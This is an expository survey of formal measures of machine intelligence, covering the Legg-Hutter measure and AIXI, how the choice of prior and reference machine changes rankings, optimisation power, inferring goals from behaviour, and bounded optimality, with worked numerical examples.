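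That last step is still a choice. If Self-AIXI only did what it expected itself to do, it would carry on with its old habits, however bad they were. Instead, it picks the best action, which by its own estimates does at least as well as following its self-prediction. It then learns from having acted that way, which improves both its self-prediction and the values it uses for the next choice.

This can go wrong on a staircase, for example. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.3 for resting at the bottom, 1 for climbing three steps, and 0 for giving up partway. If AIXI knew this, it would climb. A self-predicting agent that expects to continue with probability 1/2 at each of the two later steps values the first step at only 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25, so it rests. If it expected to continue with probability 0.6, it would value the first step at 0.36 and start climbing.

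Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's over time, but only under a condition that excludes such traps. Roughly, the agent's shortfall after actions it doesn't take must not be much larger than its shortfall after actions it takes. They conjecture that the condition holds except in some exotic cases. They also prove that, under an extra assumption, Self-AIXI learns to be optimal where that is possible, but they haven't yet shown that any interesting class of worlds and policies meets this assumption. In experiments with computable approximations, the self-predicting agent did better than the planning agent in three environments and equally well in two.

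Their version of the Legg-Hutter measure can also score an agent partway through a run, using the updated weights instead of the starting ones and counting only future rewards. It can therefore evaluate a change from the moment the agent makes it, as the switch from Settle to Pace required.

### Whether rewards are arbitrary

Somebody has to choose the reward an agent maximises, and the choice may seem arbitrary. The Legg-Hutter measure avoids relying on any one person's choice by including every computable reward rule, weighted by complexity. This is impartial in a sense, but it makes a goal's importance depend on how briefly a program can state it. A short program can specify a world that rewards pressing the same button forever, while a world that rewards curing diseases needs a very long one. Success at curing diseases therefore adds almost nothing to an agent's score, except insofar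 as the same skills help in simpler worlds.

The reward could instead come from inside the agent. Chen considers a version in which this reward is the reduction of surprise, as in the free-energy principle, but objects that nobody can test it directly. It may explain behaviour after the fact, but it doesn't provide a measurement. It would also bring back the dark-room problem, in which an agent can avoid surprise by staying in a dark, unchanging room.

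McCane (2026), in *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, tries to derive the reward from the environment itself. The proposal starts with a resource function ρ, such as program length, execution time or energy. As the name suggests, the intervention complexity of an outcome reflects how much of the resource it takes to bring that outcome about. If the resource is the number of actions, for example, an outcome ten actions away is more complex than one that is two actions away. McCane lists five properties of the resulting reward:

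- It comes from the environment rather than from an outside judge.
- It is universal.
- It is minimal.
- It is sensitive.
- It favours achievement.

The choice of resource determines whether the reward can be computed. A computer can calculate the version based on the number of actions in polynomial time, which means that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The version based on program length is uncomputable unless the agent can consult an oracle, an idealised source of answers. McCane interprets the difference between the versions with and without the oracle as the amount of information that the agent has to learn.

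This gives a different reward for each resource, so somebody still has to choose one. An agent that uses little energy might waste time. It is also unclear why an outcome's value should be determined by the effort it requires. Balancing a hundred coins on their edges is much harder than stepping out of the way of a truck, but few people would consider it the better achievement. The proposal removes the need for an outside reward by adopting a particular view of what is worth achieving.

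McCane also splits intelligence into competence, which compares the agent's performance with the best possible, and learning efficiency, which is how quickly competence improves with experience. These two scores give only a partial order of agents unless someone decides how to weigh one against the other.

### Punishment as negative reward

The Legg-Hutter measure has no punishments, since every reward is at least 0. Samuel Alexander and Marcus Hutter added them in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021), and argued that an agent's intelligence can then be negative. In their argument, each world has a mirror world, which gives a reward of −r wherever the original gives r. Each agent also has a mirror agent, which acts as the original would if every reward had the opposite sign.

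Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons ten times. In one world, each press of the left button gives a reward of 0.1 and each press of the right button gives −0.1. In the other world, the rewards are swapped. The two worlds have equal weight.

| Agent | Total in original world | Total in mirror world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner: starts left, then presses whichever button pays | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
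| Mirror learner: starts left, then presses whichever button costs | −0.8 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Always left | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The mirror learner acts in the original world exactly as the learner acts in the mirror world, so it gets the same total reward with the opposite sign. Whether a world has the same complexity as its mirror world depends on the reference machine. If every world does, the sum over all worlds also changes sign, so each agent's score is the negative of its mirror agent's score. An agent that ignores rewards is its own mirror agent, so it scores 0.

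This gives the scale a natural zero. Legg and Hutter had already said that a random agent would be the least intelligent of the agents that aren't actively trying to perform badly. The symmetric version scores the random agent 0 and places agents that do try to perform badly below it. But the mirror learner has to work out which button gives reward before it can avoid that button, so it knows as much as the learner, and its score of −0.9 reflects a perverse goal rather than a lack of knowledge.

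The zero is also odd for agents with goals of their own, because the measure counts only rewards that come from outside the agent. A chess program that always plays to win, whatever rewards it receives, does well in a world that rewards winning and equally badly in one that rewards losing. Its score is therefore 0, the same as that of a program that moves at random.

### Optimisation power

A definition can instead judge each agent by its own preferences. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, began developing such an account in a series of blog posts. *Optimisation power*, as *Measuring Optimization Power* describes it, is based on how unlikely a random process would be to produce an outcome that the agent likes at least as much as the one it achieved. If all outcomes are equally likely:

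optimisation power = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved / number of possible outcomes)

An agent that achieves the best of 1,024 outcomes exerts 10 bits of optimisation power. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of an agent that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, a fraction of 1/4, so the agent exerts 2 bits. The measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so achieving the best of 1,024 counts as 10 bits whether that outcome is far better than the rest or only slightly better.

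A single outcome isn't enough to tell skill from luck. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of one in ten million scores about 23 bits, even if they picked the numbers at random. But an agent that acts at random averages only about 1.4 bits over many trials with 1,024 equally likely outcomes. Measuring skill therefore requires averaging over many attempts. Yudkowsky also wanted intelligence to work across different domains, as Legg and Hutter did.

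The number of bits also depends on what one means by chance. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that it is unclear what counts as "a million random tries". Suppose an agent wants ten lamps to be on. If one treats every combination of on and off as equally likely, this takes 10 bits. But if the lamps share one switch, which a random process leaves on half the time, it takes only 1 bit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* addresses this with a default distribution, such as one's beliefs about what would happen if the agent didn't act. The default plays much the same role as the prior in the Legg-Hutter measure, and someone has to choose it too.

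*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) keeps the comparison with a default but leaves out the agent's preferences. It defines intelligence as raising the probability of outcomes that would be rare under passive dynamics but are valid under the domain's constraints. However, an explosion also makes a rare arrangement of rubble more likely, so the definition depends heavily on which outcomes count as valid.

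### Dividing by resources

An agent can achieve a great deal by brute force, so optimisation power alone doesn't amount to intelligence. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, one has to divide optimisation power by the resources the agent used, or by the earlier optimisation that went into making it. If two people open a safe with 1,024 combinations, one in an hour and the other in 100 hours, both exert 10 bits of optimisation power, but the first exerts 10 bits per hour and the second 0.1.

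In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky compares this idea with other definitions from Legg's catalogue of 71. One of them, by Ray Kurzweil, already includes the optimal use of limited resources, including time. The Legg-Hutter measure does not account for limits on resources.

A ratio can favour agents that attempt very little, though. An agent that exerts 1 bit in a second has a ratio three times as high as one that exerts 20 bits in a minute, even if only the second agent can solve hard problems. The ratio also requires weights to put time, energy and memory on a single scale.

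A deeper objection, from a commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, is that something is a resource only if the agent could have used it for another goal. Efficiency therefore matters for intermediate goals, since a person who saves money on food can spend it on rent. But an agent pursuing everything it ultimately values has nothing else to save its resources for, so it would make no sense to mark it down for using them all. This is an objection to using the ratio to measure how well an agent serves its own ends. It applies less when an outsider wants to compare what different agents could do with the same resources.

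### Reading goals off behaviour

Calculating an agent's optimisation power requires knowing its preferences. If a ball rolls to the lowest of a million places in a valley, it exerts about 20 bits of optimisation power if we assume it prefers low places, and none if we assume it prefers high ones. A ball has no preferences, but the same ambiguity affects people. The person who left the umbrella at home might have been careless, or might not have minded getting wet.

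Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this ambiguity into a mathematical result. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Even an observer who knows the entire policy can't recover R, because for any reward function some planner produces that policy. One could try to rule out the strange explanations by preferring the simplest one, but these pairs are also very simple:

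- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants to do anything except what they do, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any pair that explains the policy must contain enough information to produce it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. All three pairs are close to the minimum complexity because each consists of the policy and a short instruction.

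Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a reasonable explanation is more complex. It has to specify, for instance, how strongly irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, so an explanation contains choices that the behaviour doesn't settle. This argument for greater complexity is a conjecture and can be doubted. If the shortest program for a person's behaviour works by combining preferences with biases, the reasonable explanation might need hardly any extra bits.

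Their result about opposite goals doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we describe someone as having the reward R and the planner p, we can reverse the sign of R and have the planner reverse it back. The behaviour stays the same, and the description grows by only a few bits on any reasonable reference machine. So we can't use simplicity to tell a person who wants to win at chess but plays badly from one who wants to lose and is good at losing. For an agent that achieves the best of 1,024 outcomes, reversing its supposed preferences turns that outcome into the worst and reduces the agent's optimisation power from 10 bits to 0.

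More observation doesn't help, because the observer in the theorem already knows what the person would do in every situation. Acting on a guess can also go badly, because whatever an assistant does on the person's behalf, its regret under some possible reward function is at least half the maximum.

People nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have learned from observation alone. The simplest such assumption is that agents are good at getting what they want. It would settle the direction of most goals, but we can't assume it when measuring intelligence, because how good an agent is at getting what it wants is what we are trying to measure.

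## How the choice of prior changes the ranking

The Legg-Hutter measure gives more weight to simpler worlds, so someone who cares mainly about complex worlds may disagree with its ranking of agents. Weighting all worlds equally wouldn't settle the disagreement, because every agent would then get the same score.

### Why equal weights do not work

Suppose a predictor sees the first two digits of a three-digit binary string and guesses the third. There are eight such strings.

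| Predictor | Strings it gets right | Accuracy, all strings weighted equally | Accuracy, all numbers of 1s weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the last digit | 000, 011, 100, 111 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Guesses the opposite of the last digit | 001, 010, 101, 110 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Always guesses 0 | 000, 010, 100, 110 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If all eight strings count equally, every predictor is right half the time. Each pair of digits begins two strings, one ending in 0 and one in 1, so any guess is right for exactly one of them. The same holds for longer strings. Even after a million 0s, as many strings continue with a 1 as with another 0, so what a predictor has seen doesn't help it guess the next digit. Mathematicians call results like this *no-free-lunch theorems*, because a predictor can gain on some strings only by losing as much on others.

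The last column shows that even "equally" is ambiguous. A string can contain zero, one, two or three 1s. If each of these four cases has a weight of 1/4, then 000 and 111 get 1/4 each and the other six strings get 1/12 each. Repeating the last digit is now right two thirds of the time. The ranking therefore depends on which possibilities we treat as equally likely.

Agents that act face the same problem. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) adapted the Legg-Hutter measure to finite state machines, which have a fixed amount of memory, and proved a no-free-lunch result for that version. The original measure includes infinitely many worlds, which cannot all have equal weight.

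### Changing the reference machine

The simplicity prior favours worlds with short programs, but a program that is short on one reference machine may be long on another. The *invariance theorem* limits how much this matters. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a number c such that, for every x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

Each machine can run the other's programs through a translator. The number c is the length of the longer translator, and it makes little difference to the complexity of a very long string.

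But a world's weight is 2⁻ᴷ, so a 10-bit difference in K changes the weight by a factor of 1,024, and a 100-bit difference changes it by a factor of more than 10³⁰. Under the theorem, c is finite but not necessarily small.

Changing the complexity of each world by at most one bit can reverse a ranking. The specialist and the generalist from earlier faced three worlds with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Suppose that on another machine the same worlds have complexities of 1, 4 and 5 bits, and each agent's reward in each world is unchanged.

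| Agent | Score with 2, 3 and 5 bits | Score with 1, 4 and 5 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist in the simplest world | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Generalist | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Perfect except in the simplest world | 0.16 | 0.09 |

On the first machine the generalist ranks above the specialist, and on the second it ranks below.

On the first machine, the generalist gains 0.109 on the specialist in the two more complex worlds and loses 0.075 in the simplest, so its gains are about 1.5 times its losses. Changing the machine can divide the gains by up to 2ᶜ and multiply the losses by up to 2ᶜ, so the agents' order is certain to survive only if the gains are more than 2²ᶜ times the losses. The required ratio is 4 for a difference of 1 bit and about a million for a difference of 10 bits, which few pairs of interesting agents are likely to reach.

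### Priors that make AIXI fail

AIXI has the highest Legg-Hutter score, but only if AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how badly AIXI can score when the machines differ. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the sets of actions and observations are finite, and that the agent discounts later rewards so that the total is finite. Every prior they consider gives some weight to every computable world.

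Their *dogmatic prior* can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy. To make it always press the left button, for example, they describe a world that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy but gives a reward of 0 forever once it does anything else. The prior gives this world a weight of 1/2 and an ordinary mixture of all worlds a much smaller weight, say 0.005. Rescaled to add up to 1, these weights are about 99 per cent and 1 per cent. Pressing the right button then has an expected value of at most 0.0099, even if it would bring the maximum reward in every ordinary world. As long as the agent expects more than 0.01 from pressing the left button, it never tries the right one.

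The agent also never finds out that it was wrong. While it obeys, the punishing world and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged. The cautious agent at the two doors behaved in much the same way because it was certain about the second door, whereas this agent isn't certain of anything.

This has several consequences for the ranking:

- For any computable policy, including doing nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes.
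- An AIXI built with a dogmatic prior can score as close as one likes to the lowest possible score on the original measure. An agent that replaced its own prior could therefore fall from the top of the ranking almost to the bottom.
- One can also leave AIXI alone and change the measure. Give a weight of 0.99 to a world where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

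Leike and Hutter construct a different prior, the *indifference prior*, for agents that care only about a fixed number of steps, m. It comes from a machine that first reads m random bits and uses them to scramble the agent's actions. At each step, "left" is equally likely to mean left or right, so the agent's actions don't affect its expected reward, and every policy ties for the highest possible score. The effect disappears if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same.

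Comparing agents in each world separately requires no weights, but it cannot rank them if the set of worlds includes all the computable ones. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy, including AIXI, is Pareto optimal over such a set, because wherever two policies first choose different actions, some computable world rewards one choice forever and punishes the other.

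In the earlier two-room example, Probe ranked above Settle because it did at least as well in both the steady and the alternating worlds. In another possible world, the food is in the blue room at step 1, the red room at step 2, and the blue room at steps 3 and 4. Settle earns 3 there, but Probe earns 2 because it crosses to the red room for the last step. Once all computable worlds count, the partial order that avoids weights no longer ranks any agent above another.

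AIXI is also balanced Pareto optimal, but this property depends on the reference machine too. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that a policy is balanced Pareto optimal exactly when it has the maximum Legg-Hutter score.

These results rule out a general guarantee. They don't show that an ordinary programming language would make AIXI misbehave, since Leike and Hutter designed their machines to cause trouble and call them unnatural. But nobody has found a good definition of a natural machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried an approach in which one machine simulates another with a probability that depends on the length of the translator. A stable distribution would then favour the most natural machines, but no such distribution exists.

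Another idea is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine. We would still have to choose the standard machine, and the rule might not exclude all dogmatic priors. With the weights above, an ordinary program needs only about 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic machine. In the other direction, Leike and Hutter's bound on the translator grows with the complexity of the favoured policy, so it is lower for a very simple policy such as "do nothing".

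### Mistakes in prediction and in action

Solomonoff induction also depends on the reference machine, but a poor choice adds only limited loss. The true world's complexity bounds the total loss, so changing the machine raises the bound by at most c bits, however long the run. The predictor receives the next symbol whatever it guessed, so later symbols correct its mistakes.

An agent that acts may never see the evidence that would correct it. Suppose AIXI earns a reward of 1 for each digit of a sequence that it guesses correctly. Leike and Hutter describe a dogmatic prior that makes AIXI expect a terrible punishment if it departs from a policy that gets only every third digit right. AIXI therefore follows the policy, even though it may know the next digit, and earns 1/3 per digit on average, less than the 1/2 it could expect from tossing a coin.

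AIXI still learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, but not how much it would earn by acting differently.

The harm isn't permanent if an agent considers only worlds where it can always return to any state, and if it looks further and further ahead, because it then has time to benefit from exploring.

One can also add exploration to the agent, as Tor Lattimore's BayesExp does. Its average performance approaches the best possible from its current situation in every computable world, whatever the reference machine. But it sometimes has to take actions that, by its own estimate, will probably be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this performance standard by walking into a trap where nothing it does makes any difference, because every action is then as good as any other.

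### Whether simpler worlds deserve more weight

Legg and Hutter justify their weights with Occam's razor, which a counting argument partly supports. There are only finitely many programs of up to k bits, so under any prior the total weight of all worlds more complex than that must shrink towards zero as k grows. Every prior must therefore favour simple worlds in the limit. But a prior can still give most of its weight to worlds of a million bits, and the argument doesn't determine how quickly the weights should fall.

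A stronger argument comes from learning theory. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains that short descriptions are scarce because at most 2ᵏ predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer. A predictor from such a small group is unlikely to fit a lot of data by accident. If a rule is wrong at least 10 per cent of the time, the chance that it gets 200 independent examples right is at most 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in ten billion. There are at most 1,024 rules of up to 10 bits, so the chance that any bad one among them fits all the examples is less than one in a million. There may be a trillion rules of up to 40 bits, and for those the same calculation gives no guarantee.

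This argument doesn't assume that the truth is simple. It doesn't depend on the rules being simple either, because any 1,024 rules chosen in advance would give the same guarantee. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* discusses Daniel Herrmann's "Anti-Occam" algorithm, which considers only the most complex hypotheses. The calculation also requires independent examples from one source, whereas an agent's actions affect what it sees next.

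In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) reject Occam's razor as a basis for the Legg-Hutter measure. They welcome judging intelligence by how well an agent decides in many environments, but they know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They call "simplicity" vague and point out that people interpret it very differently. They also argue that simplicity and complexity coexist in nature, where particles combine into planets and cells into animals.

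Some of these objections are weaker than others. Kolmogorov complexity is exact once we choose a reference machine, so only that choice is vague. A short program can produce a complicated world, so galaxies and mammals are compatible with simple laws. Dominitz and Manski also criticise scientists who pick one hypothesis when several fit the data, but the Legg-Hutter measure keeps every world and gives each a weight.

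Dominitz and Manski's work on missing data supports the main objection better. Suppose 2 per cent of people answer an election poll, and 60 per cent of those who answer support a candidate. If the other 98 per cent support the candidate at the same rate, total support is 60 per cent. Without any assumption about the people who didn't answer, it could be anything from 1.2 to 99.2 per cent. A larger poll with the same response rate doesn't narrow this range. Equal support in the two groups is the simplest assumption, and Dominitz and Manski note that Occam's razor gives it a surface appeal. If a prior favours it for that reason, further answers from the same kind of people will never correct the prior, because those answers are equally likely whatever the other people think.

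A defender of the measure could say that its weights are more like the marks for exam questions than beliefs about what is true. Evidence about the real world then couldn't refute them, but people who wanted to test agents on other worlds would have no reason to accept them. The forum post *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* makes a related complaint about Solomonoff's prior, which depends only on how a hypothesis is written and not on what it implies about the world.

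### Leaving out tiny worlds or choosing realistic ones

Before Leike and Hutter, Hibbard showed that the Legg-Hutter measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of reference machine. Much of the problem comes from worlds with very short programs, since a single such world can dominate the score. *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2011) repeats this conclusion.

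We could exclude very small worlds, but the result depends on the cutoff. If we drop every world of fewer than 3 bits from the example with three worlds, the same two worlds remain on both machines, and the generalist ranks above the specialist on both. The agent that is perfect except in the simplest world now comes first. If we instead drop every world of fewer than 4 bits, one world remains on the first machine and two remain on the second. This remedy assumes that small worlds don't matter and that somebody can say which worlds count as small. It also can't exclude the indifference prior, because that prior's machine has no programs of m bits or fewer.

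The weights can also be based on the worlds that agents actually meet. Goertzel has argued for weighting environments and goals this way, and José Hernández-Orallo has also worked on more realistic distributions. Anyone designing a practical test has to decide how to weight worlds in any case. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) worked towards a test that an examiner can stop at any time, and such a test can include only a limited number of worlds.

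Suppose an agent meets the simplest world 20 per cent of the time, the middle one 30 per cent and the most complex one 50 per cent. The specialist in the simplest world then scores 0.2, the generalist 0.7, and the agent that is perfect except in the simplest world 0.8. These scores seem closer to what an employer would want to know. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of Google's self-driving car, which would do worse than AIXI in worlds that have nothing to do with driving. But nobody should want to be a passenger while AIXI learns to drive from scratch.

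Realistic weights assume that we know how often each world occurs, and for whom. A taxi driver and a deep-sea diver would need different lists of worlds, and both lists would become outdated as conditions changed. The weights also reward knowledge that the agent's designers built in. With enough memory, an agent could store a correct action for every situation on its list and still fail in a new one. Such weights may be fine for choosing a driver, but they are less useful for defining general intelligence.

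### Judging agents by the worst case

Dominitz and Manski set out two criteria that don't need a prior. *Maximin* compares agents by the worst result each could get in any possible world. *Minimax regret* looks at how much each agent falls short of the best possible result in each world, and prefers the agent whose largest shortfall is smallest. Applied to the agents at the two doors, the criteria disagree:

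| Agent | Reward if door B pays 10 | Reward if door B pays 0 | Worst reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Curious | 100 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

Maximin ranks the cautious agent first, because that agent never earns less than 10. Minimax regret ranks the curious agent first, because at worst that agent earns 1 less than it could have. A weighted average also ranks the curious agent first, as long as the chance of door B paying 10 is above about 1.1 per cent. Decision theory doesn't determine which criterion is the most intelligent, as Dominitz and Manski acknowledge.

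Maximin and minimax regret also produce ties if every computable world is included. In one such world, the reward is 0 whatever the agent does, so all agents tie under maximin. For any agent with a definite first action, there is also a world where that action leads to a reward of 0 forever and every other action leads to the maximum. All such agents therefore have the largest possible regret and tie under minimax regret.

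The criteria are useful only if somebody first rules out most worlds. Dominitz and Manski suggest that intelligence might consist in specifying a realistic set of possible worlds, neither so small that it assumes things nobody knows nor so large that it ignores good evidence. They admit that "realistic" and "credible" then need defining. A worst-case ranking depends on a yes-or-no decision about each world instead of on weights, and a world that barely qualifies for the set can determine the whole result.

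### Preferring the weakest hypothesis

Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, proposes choosing hypotheses by weakness instead of simplicity. A hypothesis here is a rule that permits some outcomes and excludes others, and it is *weaker* the more outcomes it permits. The learner discards every rule that gets the examples wrong and picks the weakest of the rest, because a rule that excludes more than the evidence requires is more likely to fail later.

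Bennett starts with a finite *vocabulary* of facts that an agent's body can register or bring about. A statement is a set of facts that can all be true together, and a rule is also a statement. A rule's weakness is the number of statements that include everything in it. The shortest rule is often also the weakest, but not always. *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (Bennett, 2022) gives an example with six statements, in which one rule requires only the fact z, found in two of the statements, and another requires both j and k, found together in four. Both rules give the right answers for the learner's examples. A learner that prefers short rules chooses z, while one that prefers weak rules chooses j and k, which leaves more possibilities open.

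The proof that weak rules are better assumes that every task the vocabulary can state is equally likely. Under this assumption, each additional outcome a rule permits doubles the calculated chance that it will also work for a larger task. Because the vocabulary is finite, a computer can calculate weakness exactly, which it can't do for Kolmogorov complexity.

Bennett tested the idea on binary addition and multiplication. Each problem was a string of eight digits, four for the input and four for the answer, so there were 16 correct strings for each operation. A program saw some of them and found the weakest rule and the shortest rule that fitted. It then used each rule to fill in a missing digit in all 16 strings. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples. These are the results for addition:

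| Examples seen | Weakest rule completely right | Shortest rule completely right | Correct strings recovered by weakest rule | Correct strings recovered by shortest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 75% | 48% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 91% | 69% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 98% | 91% |

With 10 or 14 examples, the weakest rule was completely right at least twice as often. With 6 examples, the difference is well within the margin of error (about 4 percentage points for each rule). The last two columns are less informative because wrong strings don't count against a rule there, and a rule that permitted everything would recover every correct string.

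*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) describes the experimental advantage as an improvement of 110 to 500 per cent. These figures seem to be ratios between the two success rates, not increases. In the first row, for example, the rates are 11 and 10 per cent, so the ratio is 110 per cent but the improvement is only a tenth. The experiment also measured a rule's length by the number of facts in it, so it didn't compare weakness with Kolmogorov complexity. Bennett argues that such a comparison would again require a reference machine.

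*Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* (Bennett, 2026) renames weakness "freedom" and compares two ways of choosing from the same pool of trained neural networks. Choosing the network with the most freedom beat choosing by performance on validation data in 29 of 30 cases. But the freedom method also had access to unlabelled inputs from the wider task, which may explain part of its success.

Bennett also has an explanation for why simple hypotheses so often work. If the vocabulary contained every possible fact, a single fact could express any rule, and all rules would be equally simple. Real vocabularies are limited, and evolution or human designers shape them to make versatile rules short, so simplicity correlates with success without causing it.

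But weakness also depends on the vocabulary, because adding or removing facts changes how many statements include a given rule. Bennett answers that the agent's body determines the vocabulary, so nobody has to choose it. This works for one agent learning in one body, but an examiner comparing a person with a machine that has different sensors would need a common vocabulary. Treating all the tasks in that vocabulary as equally likely raises the same question as the three-digit strings did, where the best predictor depended on whether we counted strings or numbers of 1s.

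## Computing limits and agents that are part of their world

Whatever prior one chooses, a program's score on the Legg-Hutter measure doesn't depend on how long it takes to compute its policy, because every environment in the measure waits for the agent's action. Two chess programs that always choose the same moves get the same score, even if one takes a century per move and would lose every tournament game on time.

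These environments also can't access the agent's program, which runs outside them. They can withhold rewards or ignore the agent's actions, but they can't copy, slow down or rewrite the program. Orseau and Ring (2012) point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that an actual agent designed to get the highest score would compute forever and never act.

### Testing agents on random programs

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the measure into a practical test by sampling worlds. Their reference machine used an extended version of BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. They generated random programs and used each one as a world that read the agent's actions and printed a reward and an observation. Random sampling produces short programs more often, and this replaces the measure's weights, so the examiner can take a plain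 average of the rewards. They called this average the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

With this method, nobody has to calculate how complex a world is. For the C-Test, finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program required running more than two trillion programs. The drawback is that the examiner knows the length of one program for each world, but not whether a shorter one exists.

Some programs run forever without producing a reward, and no general method can identify them all. Legg and Veness discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps in one round, which left about 90 per cent of the programs. Rewards ranged from −100 to 100, and a random bit in each program determined whether its rewards changed sign, so an agent that acted at random averaged 0.

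They tested six agents, listed here from the lowest score to the highest in runs of 100,000 rounds:

- Random chooses every action at random.
- Freq usually takes the action with the best average reward so far and ignores its observations.
- Q(0) learns how much reward to expect from each action in each situation.
- Q(λ) does the same, but also gives earlier actions credit for later rewards.
- HLQ(λ) also adjusts its own learning rate.
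- MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by learning a model of the world and simulating possible futures.

This is the order Legg and Veness expected. MC-AIXI did not lead in shorter runs, apparently because its world model takes a long time to learn. Small changes to the reference machine had little effect on the results. This suggests that an ordinary reference machine can produce a sensible ranking, but they tried only one language.

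The 1,000-step limit applied to the worlds, not to the agents. MC-AIXI needed so much computing that Legg and Veness tested it on fewer programs than the other agents, but the extra computing didn't count against its score. Letting it run more simulations before each action consistently raised its score.

### The best program for a given machine

A definition can account for computing time if it ranks programs on a particular machine. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), imagine a machine that runs a program in short time steps while the world carries on. If the program hasn't decided by the end of a step, the machine does nothing or repeats its last action. On this machine the two chess programs have different policies, because the slow one makes no move before its time runs out.

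Russell and Subramanian compare four standards of rationality:

- A *perfectly rational* agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility. No real program can do this in a world of any complexity, because working out the best action takes time.
- A *calculatively rational* agent eventually finds the action that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program might meet this standard but take 10⁵⁰ times too long.
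- A *metalevel rational* agent chooses the best way to think about each decision. But this choice also takes time, and it is often harder than the decision itself.
- A *bounded-optimal* agent runs the best program that its machine can run.

In symbols, the last standard is

best program = the program l, among all programs that machine M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

Here E is a set of worlds with a probability for each, and V is the expected utility of running l on M in those worlds. Some program always meets this standard. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2 to the power of 67,108,864 programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results at tournament chess, even if nobody knows which.

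One of Russell and Subramanian's examples is a mail-sorting machine that has to read each address before the next letter arrives. Suppose it has three ways of reading an address, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn an average of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within 10 seconds. When it does, the machine acts on the best answer it has, and earns nothing if it has none.

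| Program | Expected reward | Expected reward on a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2-second method only | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 5-second method only | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 7-second method only | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| All three in turn | 0.25 | 0.435 |

The 7-second method finishes in time for 30 per cent of letters, so it averages 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, less than the 5-second method. On the faster machine it finishes in time for 65 per cent of letters and comes first. The ranking therefore depends on the machine, much as the Legg-Hutter ranking depends on the reference machine, but here the machine is a real computer that somebody can inspect.

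Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard that depends less on the machine's exact speed. A program is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as any program on the original machine on sufficiently complex problems. They construct such a program, which works even if the deadline is unknown, by running a series of methods, each designed for a deadline twice as long as the one before. In the example with three methods, this program on a machine four times as fast always does at least as well as the best program on the original machine.

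Sanmay Das considers bounded optimality the right goal for designing agents, but he points out that somebody has to decide which problems the agent should expect. Even then, he says, it is usually impossible to find the best program and prove it is the best. Russell and Subramanian also expect strict bounded optimality to be hard beyond simple cases. They add that a small agent that learns may never settle on one best program, and may have to keep rewriting itself as it becomes obsolete.

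### Efficient learning and the lookup table

A lookup table that lists the right answer to every question is fast, so it could be bounded-optimal if it fits in memory. But it never learns anything. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that skill is a product of intelligence and not intelligence itself, because developers can "buy" skill with unlimited prior knowledge or training data. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills:

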